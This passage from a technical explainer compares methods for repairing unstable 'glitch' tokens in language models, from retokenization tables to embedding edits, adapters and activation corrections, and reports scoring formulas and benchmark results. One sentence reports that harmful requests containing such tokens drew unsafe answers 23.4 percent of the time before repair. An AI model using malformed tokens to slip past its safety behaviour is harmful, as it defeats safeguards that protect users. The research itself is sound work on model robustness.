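Deleting further rules, so that the parts also split, did not solve the problem. With one more level of deletions, the share of fixed tokens fell to 33.14 percent in Llama but rose to 44.23 percent in Qwen. With two more levels, it was 37.84 percent in Llama and 38.61 percent in Qwen. The number of broken tokens grew each time.

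Tang and colleagues then kept the merge rules unchanged and replaced only the unstable tokens. This protected words like "Infrastructure", but replacing each token with its two parts still fixed only 38 to 44 percent of failures in three models. Spelling each token out in single characters or bytes fixed 48 to 54 percent.

About half of the failures therefore persisted without the suspicious token. Some of these strings may be difficult however they are tokenized. But the replacement tokens may also cause failures, because a long run of single bytes is an unusual input and the parts of an unstable token can be unstable too. To separate these explanations, the researchers had to look for a better way to split the strings.

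### Searching for a replacement for each token

GlitchPatch looks for a separate replacement for each unstable token:

1. It finds the ways to build the same bytes from tokens that passed all three tests. These can include tokens that BPE never used on the way to the original one.
2. It ranks the possible sequences with a quick score and keeps the best eight.
3. It puts each of the eight into complete prompts. The model must pass one repetition, one spelling and one length test, and then answers twelve more questions, four for each task.
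4. It tests the winner with four new questions. If the model fails any of them, the original token stays.

The quick score J estimates how likely a sequence is to fail:

J = Σ f(v) + 0.5 · Σ f(u, v) + 0.02 · added tokens

Here f(v) is the share of three test questions that the model fails on the piece v, and f(u, v) is the same share for two neighbouring pieces, u and v. A lower score is better. If the model fails no questions on either piece alone but fails one in three on the pair, the score is 0.5 × 0.33 + 0.02, or about 0.19.

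The twelve questions give each remaining sequence a utility U:

U = newly passed / 12 − 2 · newly failed / passed before − 0.02 · added tokens / 8

Suppose the model passes four of the twelve questions with the original token. One replacement fixes six of the eight failures but breaks one of the four passes, and adds two tokens. Its utility is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.005 = −0.005. Another fixes five failures, breaks no passes and adds three tokens, for a utility of about 0.41. The search accepts only replacements with a utility above 0.05, so it chooses the second.

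The result is a table of replacements. When a user's text contains a listed token, the software swaps the token's number for the numbers of the new sequence before the model runs, without changing the text.

On average, this fixed 85.10 percent of the unstable tokens in ten models, ranging from 80.50 percent in Gemma 4 E4B to 91.04 percent in Llama 3.1 70B. The unstable share of the vocabulary fell from 14.88 to 2.27 percent. No normal token broke, and none could have, because the table contains only unstable tokens and the model's input is unchanged when it is tested on a normal one.

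A search through eight sequences might find one that passes by luck, although the final tests use different prompts from the search. In Qwen3.8, trying eight sequences per token fixed 87.50 percent of failures, and trying sixteen fixed 87.93 percent. When the researchers used only the quick score, without the complete prompts, they still fixed 85.34 percent. That score measures only single pieces and neighbouring pairs, although in a two-piece replacement the pair is the whole string. Sequences of reliable pieces therefore usually work, which is good evidence that most of these strings are not too difficult in themselves.

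### Repairs inside the model

Three other methods change the model instead of its input. In their earlier paper, Tang and colleagues introduced GlitchEdit, which edits embeddings without training. The version they compared with GlitchPatch mixes a token's embedding with those of up to ten normal neighbours and keeps the mixture if the model behaves better. It fixed 58.39 percent of failures in the ten models.

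When changing one vector is enough to repair a token, that vector probably caused the problem. The edit does not teach the model how to spell the token, so the old vector or its neighbours must already have contained most of the necessary information. In models with tied embeddings, the edit also changes how the model writes the token, so a successful repair cannot show whether the problem was in reading or writing.

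Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, add a small trainable adapter to the feed-forward parts of the later layers. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + λ · (α / r) · A · B

A and B are narrow matrices of width r, and α scales their effect. Both r and α are 4. One of the original weight matrices in Llama 2 7B has about 45 million weights, while A and B together have about 60,000. The gate λ is 1 if the prompt contains a listed unstable token and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues train A and B on the unstable tokens with the correct answers and keep the original weights fixed.

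GlitchCleaner fixed 70.73 percent of failures in the same comparison. Its gate signals only that a listed token is present, not which one. For the adapter to produce the right string for each repaired token, the tokens' hidden states must still differ in the later layers. But the adapter may have memorised which string goes with which hidden state, so its success does not show that the original model had encoded the spellings.

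GlitchProber uses activations to detect unstable tokens, and it also corrects activations in the later layers. Zhang and colleagues look for neurons with values above 1 for more than 99 percent of normal tokens, and for neurons with values that never exceed 1 for normal tokens. When an unstable token appears, they add a number to the values of the first group and divide the values of the second group by another number.

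In a simpler version, Zhang and colleagues always added 1.5 and divided by 4. This fixed 59.22 percent of Llama 2 7B Chat's failures, compared with 62.58 percent when they calculated the numbers for that model. The fixed correction contains no information about any particular string, so in these cases the model must already have had enough information to write the string. However, their single prompt also flagged many tokens that the model may only have altered or wrapped in other text. Changing the activations could have changed the form of the answer without improving how the model read the token.

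GlitchProber fixed only 24.63 percent of failures in the ten-model comparison. Zhang et al. and Fan et al. both found the largest differences between normal and unstable tokens in the later layers. But a faulty input vector can produce a small difference that grows from layer to layer, so the fault may begin before the layers where the difference is largest.

Fine-tuning the whole model does little to locate the cause because it changes every part of the model at once. It can also badly damage the model. After Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 3,000 repetition examples, its MMLU score fell from 45.3 to 22.9 percent, slightly below chance. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, the score fell only from 46.4 to 42.3 percent, so the damage depends on how the model is trained.

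### How fair the comparison is

Tang and colleagues ran the comparison and also designed GlitchEdit, one of the three methods compared. Other groups developed the other two and reported better results for them than Tang and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues reported a repair rate of 50.06 percent for GlitchProber, and Fan and colleagues reported 86.88 percent for GlitchCleaner.

Part of the difference comes from how the methods were tested. The papers on both rival methods measured repetition in five older models, and GlitchCleaner was trained on the same tokens and prompts later used to score it. In Llama 3.1 8B, GlitchCleaner repaired 95.09 percent of failures in its own paper and 68.07 percent in the comparison.

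The rebuilt GlitchCleaner may also have differed from the original. The adapter has no effect when the gate is closed, so it should not break any normal tokens, yet 713 of almost 1.6 million tokens broke in the comparison. Either the gate worked differently or the test prompts contained a listed token.

GlitchPatch's lead is therefore weak evidence about where the fault lies. A repair at the input should work best if the fault is in the input vector, but the methods also differ in how much information they use and how well the researchers tuned them.

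### Did the repair restore understanding?

Two of the three tests, spelling and counting, involve letters, and splitting a word can help with those even if the model learned the word well. In *Broken Tokens?*, splitting ordinary words into characters raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5 to 73.5 percent, which removed about a fifth of the errors. Some of GlitchPatch's successes on these two tests therefore probably didn't depend on the token being faulty. On the third test, repetition, GlitchPatch still fixed 82.24 percent of the failing tokens on average.

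Tests that resemble normal use are more informative. Tang and colleagues took 2,000 unstable tokens from each of five models, whether or not any method had repaired them. The models had to answer a question about something with the token in its name, copy a sentence containing the token, and complete a piece of code that used it as an identifier. The table compares average accuracy on these tasks with the earlier results:

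| Method | What it changes | Failures fixed | Accuracy on the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | nothing | – | 45.2% |
| GlitchProber | activations in later layers | 24.63% | 46.8% |
| GlitchEdit | the token's embedding | 58.39% | 51.9% |
| GlitchCleaner | later layers, through an adapter | 70.73% | 57.9% |
| GlitchPatch | the tokens in the input | 85.10% | 67.8% |

GlitchPatch removed about 41 percent of the errors in these tasks, roughly half what its fix rate would suggest. GlitchProber removed about 3 percent, so most of its repairs seem to have little effect beyond the original tests. The published results include no scores for ordinary strings, so we cannot tell how many of the remaining errors occur because the tasks are hard.

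The questions about names are the best evidence that the models had misread the tokens, because a model can answer them without copying the string. Accuracy on them rose from 43.7 to 69.3 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra judged whether each answer was relevant, and its judgements matched human ones on 94 percent of a sample of 50.

A second check measured how well each model predicted the 32 tokens that followed an unstable one. These tokens were the same before and after the repair, but prediction error on them still fell by 3.8 percent on average. This improvement must come from how the models process the repaired string as input, since the test does not require them to generate it.

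But most prompts don't depend on any one token. In four general benchmarks, GlitchPatch replaced a token in 489 test items across the ten models. Only seven outcomes changed, five for the better and two for the worse.

Tang and colleagues also report that unsafe answers to harmful requests containing unstable tokens fell from 23.4 to 6.1 percent. They don't report results for the same requests without those tokens, so the tokens' own effect is unknown.

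### Tokens without an alternative

In Qwen3.8, 1,473 of the 29,451 unstable tokens (5 percent) have no usable alternative sequence. They are mostly single bytes, which have no smaller parts, and other very short tokens, which may split only into pieces that are unstable themselves. The experiment is impossible for these tokens because nobody can give the model the same text in another form, so researchers can't use it to distinguish a faulty vector from a difficult string.

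Tokens with more alternative sequences were easier to repair. GlitchPatch fixed 85.4 percent of tokens with one to three alternatives and 98.7 percent of those with more than 50. Having more sequences to choose from probably helps, but longer strings can also be split in more ways, so the two groups contain different kinds of text.

For about another 5.6 percent of the unstable tokens, the best replacement had a positive utility that did not exceed the search's threshold of 0.05. Some of these strings may be difficult for the model however the tokenizer splits them. Only about 0.1 percent failed all twelve questions in their original form. Some questions are easy to guess, such as whether the string's length is within a given range, but the result suggests that few of the tokens are completely opaque to the model.

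### Why each checkpoint needs its own table

A table of replacements works only for the version of the model, or checkpoint, it was built for. Changing the vocabulary can change which token each number refers to. Even with the same vocabulary, further training can make an unstable token stable or spoil a piece that a replacement relies on. Tang and colleagues therefore rebuild the table after every change to the weights. Rebuilding took 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

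The two Llama 3.1 models share a vocabulary, so software could apply the 8B model's table to the 70B model unchanged. This would be a useful test of transfer. If most replacements also worked in the larger model, the two models would have many reliable pieces in common, even where they fail on different whole tokens. Tang and colleagues built a separate table for each model and do not report trying this.
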